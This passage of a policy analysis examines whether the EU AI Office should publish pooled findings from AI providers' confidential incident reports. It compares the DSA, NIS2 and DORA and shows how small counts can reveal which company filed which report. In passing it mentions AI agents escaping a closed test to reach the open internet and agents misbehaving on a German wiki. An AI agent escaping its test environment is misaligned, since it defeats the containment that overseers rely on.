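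The 2028 evaluation of the AI Office is the most natural place for cross-provider findings. The Commission could hardly judge whether the Office has enough staff without saying roughly how many Model Reports and incident reports those staff handle. But it could discuss the Office's budget and powers without mentioning any risks. By then the Office may also have deleted some of the reports from 2025 and 2026.

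### Three laws that require pooled reports

Other EU laws require authorities to combine information from companies or regulators, but only one of the three below expressly makes the result public.

| Law | Who combines the information | How often | Must the result be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 35(2) | The European Board for Digital Services, with the Commission | Every year | Yes |
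| NIS2 cybersecurity directive, Article 23(9) | Member states' contact points, then the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA | Every three months; ENISA reports its findings every six months | No, the findings go to groups of national authorities |
| DORA regulation for finance, Article 22(2) | The EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets | Every year | Not expressly |
| AI Act, rules on models | Nobody | | |

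The duty in the DSA is the closest model for the AI Office because it also concerns systemic risks. Every year, a board of national regulators must identify the most prominent and recurrent risks on very large platforms and search engines, along with best practices for reducing them.

The first Digital Services Act report on systemic risks online came out on 18 November 2025. It was based on an analysis of platforms' published risk assessments and independent audits, according to Eurochild, a children's rights network that also contributed observations to it. Its findings covered mental health, the protection of minors and emerging technologies, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) dated its second report 1 July 2026.

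*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026), a study from a Berlin research institute, found that the first report mostly summarised documents that were already public. The report followed the DSA's four risk areas and did not work out which risks occurred more often or how they varied between countries. It attributed claims to "several" platforms and civil society organisations without naming them, so readers could not trace a risk to a type of service. It also listed safeguards without judging whether they worked.

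Watolla also complains that the report leaves out foreseeable risks. This criticism is less convincing, because the sentence she quotes seems to mean instead that the report gives no overview of risks that had materialised.

A vague report can also mislead. The headline of Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* says the Commission considered the platforms' risk management generally effective. Yet the 48-page report, as Watolla quotes it, warns that nothing in it assesses whether platforms comply with the law.

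The platforms' own assessments were part of the problem, because their ratings could not be averaged. Snapchat rated the severity of risks on three levels, Pinterest on four and Meta on five, while Google used no scale. Meta put child sexual abuse material on Facebook at tier 5 before safeguards and tier 2 afterwards, while Pinterest rated illegal content as a whole at "medium" and then "low".

The AI Office would have the same difficulty because signatories to the Code define their own risk tiers. A statement that four models had reached their companies' highest tier could cover four different levels of danger. The Office would need to translate the tiers into a common scale before counting models.

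Regulators reporting under the Digital Services Act (DSA) could quote platforms' risk assessments because platforms must publish them. The AI Office would be working from confidential reports. The public would therefore learn more from its findings than from a summary of published documents, but the findings would also be more likely to expose something a company had kept private.

The other two laws, NIS2 and DORA, involve confidential incident reports, as the Office's work does. Under NIS2, companies in sectors such as energy, transport and health report cybersecurity incidents to national authorities. Each member state then sends ENISA a summary with anonymised, aggregated data on incidents, cyber threats and near misses. DORA requires a yearly report, also anonymised and aggregated, on major computer incidents in the financial sector. The report must give at least the number of incidents,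 their nature and impact, the remedies and the costs.

Both laws cover thousands of companies, so a figure such as "40 incidents at banks" doesn't identify any of them. Perhaps a dozen companies make the most capable AI models, so a similar figure about them could be easier to trace to one company.

### An example with seven incident reports

Suppose the AI Office supervises only four providers, A to D, and receives seven incident reports in a year. All the figures are invented.

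| | Cyber breaches | Health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Provider B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Provider C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Provider D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **All reports** | **5** | **2** | **7** |
| Providers behind the figure | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Passes a three-provider rule? | Yes | No | Yes |

Statistical offices often publish a figure about businesses only if at least three businesses contributed to it, because with two, each could subtract its own number and learn the other's. The AI Act contains no such rule, but the AI Office could adopt one.

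Under this rule, the Office could publish the cyber count of five, because A, B and C all contributed to it. It could also publish the total of seven, which comes from four providers. It would have to withhold the health count of two, which comes only from A and D. But if the notice listed health as the only other category, readers could subtract five from seven and find the withheld count.

Statisticians deal with this by withholding a second figure, so that the first can't be found by subtraction. Here the Office would also have to withhold either the total or the cyber count, since any one of the three numbers can be calculated from the other two.

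If A's three breaches become public, as several incidents did in 2026, B can subtract those three and its own one from the published count of five, which leaves one. B then knows that either C or D reported a breach, but cannot tell which from the numbers alone. If D has said publicly that it had no breaches, or a newspaper has reported trouble at C, B can be fairly sure that C reported the breach.

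The inferences become stronger if all four of A's cases are public and the Office also announces that the seven reports came from four providers. The other three reports must then have come from B, C and D, one each. Two were about breaches and one was about health. D knows that the health report was its own, so it can be sure that B and C both reported breaches. B knows only that one of C and D reported a breach and the other reported a health case.

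The three-provider rule itself reveals information about other companies. Company A knows that three of the five breaches were its own. Because the Office publishes a figure only when at least three companies contributed to it, A can infer that two other companies reported one breach each.

Frequent updates would make it easier to identify the provider behind a report. If the Office raised the total number of reports from seven to eight in the same month that a hospital publicly complained about a model's advice, most readers would guess that the model's provider had filed the eighth.

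### What changes when there are only a few providers

The group of providers that actually file incident reports may be as small as the one in the example. If only OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents by November 2026, the three-provider rule would have blocked publication of every count, including the total. The rule would have protected very little, because Virkkunen had already named both companies.

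A fixed minimum is therefore a poor fit for the AI Office, because it can let through figures that expose a company, as in the example, and block figures that reveal nothing new. The Office would do better to check each figure against what is already public, consider what a well-informed competitor could work out from it, and decide whether that would harm an interest that Article 78 protects. If B learns that C reported one breach, that may embarrass C, but it reveals nothing about how C builds or secures its models. The harm could be serious, though, if B learns that the breach involved stolen model weights that C has not yet recovered.

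The Office also has to decide what counts as one incident, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists among the field's unsolved problems. It is unclear when one incident ends and the next begins, or whether the same failure in many deployments counts once or many times. For example, the agents on the German wiki could count as one incident or several thousand.

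Incidents are also hard to categorise, and reasonable people may classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues point out that any scheme becomes outdated as the technology changes, but that revising it breaks comparisons over time. Counting reports instead of incidents would avoid part of this problem, since each report is a dated document, but the count would reflect companies' filing habits at least as much as their models' behaviour.

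### Safer ways to publish

The Office could describe a type of failure that several providers share instead of publishing a table of counts. This would often be more useful and expose less. For example, "More than one provider reported that agents reached the open internet from a closed test" gives other companies something to check without revealing how many reports there were or who sent them. The Office would have to choose the level of detail carefully, because naming the software involved might help attackers, while a statement like "agents sometimes misbehave" would be too vague to be useful.

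Delaying publication works well against security risks, because a signatory should have fixed the weakness behind an incident, if it can, by the time it sends its final report. A yearly summary of resolved incidents only would rarely point attackers to an unfixed weakness. Delay does little to prevent identification and may make it easier, since more of A's cases will have become public by the time B does its subtraction.

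Ranges hide small numbers better, but their lower limits can still reveal information. If the Office described both the total and the cyber count as "five to nine", the number of health reports could be anything from zero to four. But B could subtract A's three reports and its own one from the lower limit of five, and would know that someone else had reported at least one breach. If the Office instead wrote "fewer than ten", B could conclude only that the others had filed between zero and five reports. However, readers could not see most changes from one year to the next.

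If a danger is urgent, the Office should not wait until it has enough reports to publish a statistic without exposing any one company. Article 78(4) leaves intact any power the Commission has to issue warnings, and the Commission can base a warning on one company's report or on five without disclosing the number.

Joint forecasts, which the Signatory Taskforce has discussed, can expose every member's plans when the group is small. Suppose three companies expect their first model in a higher risk tier in 2027, 2028 and 2030. If the Office published the range and the median, it would reveal all three answers, though without names. Each company could then exclude its own answer and learn the other two.

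A rounded average would reveal less. The Office could also let outside forecasters combine the companies' estimates with public evidence, so that no published number is a single company's estimate. Either method would give the public a rough idea of when companies expect more dangerous models.

### Arguments for publishing

The best reason to publish is that companies could learn from one another's failures. A company may dismiss one strange result in its own tests, while the AI Office may know that two competitors saw the same thing. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) call for joint incident reporting so that other platforms and regions can learn from individual findings. Using public information on 24 countries, they found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss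 sharing.

The Office can warn companies privately, much as DORA lets financial supervisors give individual firms anonymised information about similar threats. This is clearly better than publishing while a weakness remains unfixed, but a private warning does not normally reach the businesses that build on the models. A public summary some months later would reach them.

Publication would also let people judge the Office itself. The public does not know even roughly how many incident reports the Office received in its first year of enforcement, or how many led to a request for information. The amended Act requires the Office to get adequate resources, and members of the European Parliament could debate what is adequate more sensibly if they knew its workload.

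Critics could answer that counts are misleading, because a rise may mean that models have become more dangerous, that companies have become better at noticing problems, or that one company has started to report more cautiously. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. A company with fewer people watching might therefore report fewer incidents.

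That is a good objection to ranking companies by their incident counts, or to presenting the total as a measure of danger. It is much weaker against figures on the Office's own work. The numbers of reports it received, followed up and closed would be accurate whatever the reasons for them, and the Office could explain in a sentence what they do not measure.

### Arguments against publishing

A provider that expects its words to reappear in a public summary, even anonymously, may write shorter and more guarded reports. It may also decide that a doubtful case is not "serious", since the legal definition is vague enough to allow this.

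Publishing counts drawn from several providers' reports should do little to make companies less candid, because a count quotes nobody. Companies face a far greater risk of bad publicity from journalists and from the Commission's own spokespeople, who have confirmed individual reports by company name. Reporting is also compulsory and the Commission can now impose fines, but this is only partly reassuring because a fine is hard to justify where the law is unclear. Descriptions of failures need more care, since a company might recognise its own wording and become less candid. The Office could show companies a draft and let them object to particular phrases, but not to publication itself.

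Security is a more serious objection to publishing cross-provider findings than to most other publications. If the Office announces that most leading models share a weakness, attackers learn that the same method may work nearly everywhere, whereas a finding about one company's model exposes only one target. Even a long delay in publication may not be enough if some of the affected models have openly available weights.

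The Office should keep findings that would help attackers confidential, or describe only the remedy. But publishing many other shared weaknesses would help the companies' competitors improve and be of little use to a criminal. For example, the Office could announce that several companies had no clear rule on who may halt a test, or that they noticed escaped agents only after outsiders complained. This is a reason to sort findings by how useful they are to attackers, which the Office's safety staff should be able to do.

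The example shows why the risk of identifying providers is the hardest objection to answer with statistical methods alone. When there are four providers and one reports far more than the others, almost any exact breakdown reveals something about individual providers. The one that reports most could suffer most, because readers will guess that most of the reports are its own. Competitors might then conclude that they are better off reporting less.

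However, the Office could ask each company whether it agrees to an exact count, and publish a range or a description in words if one refuses. Companies whose incidents are already in the newspapers would lose little by agreeing. From an annual total of seven, with no breakdown or number of providers, A's competitors could work out little more than that somebody else had also filed a report.
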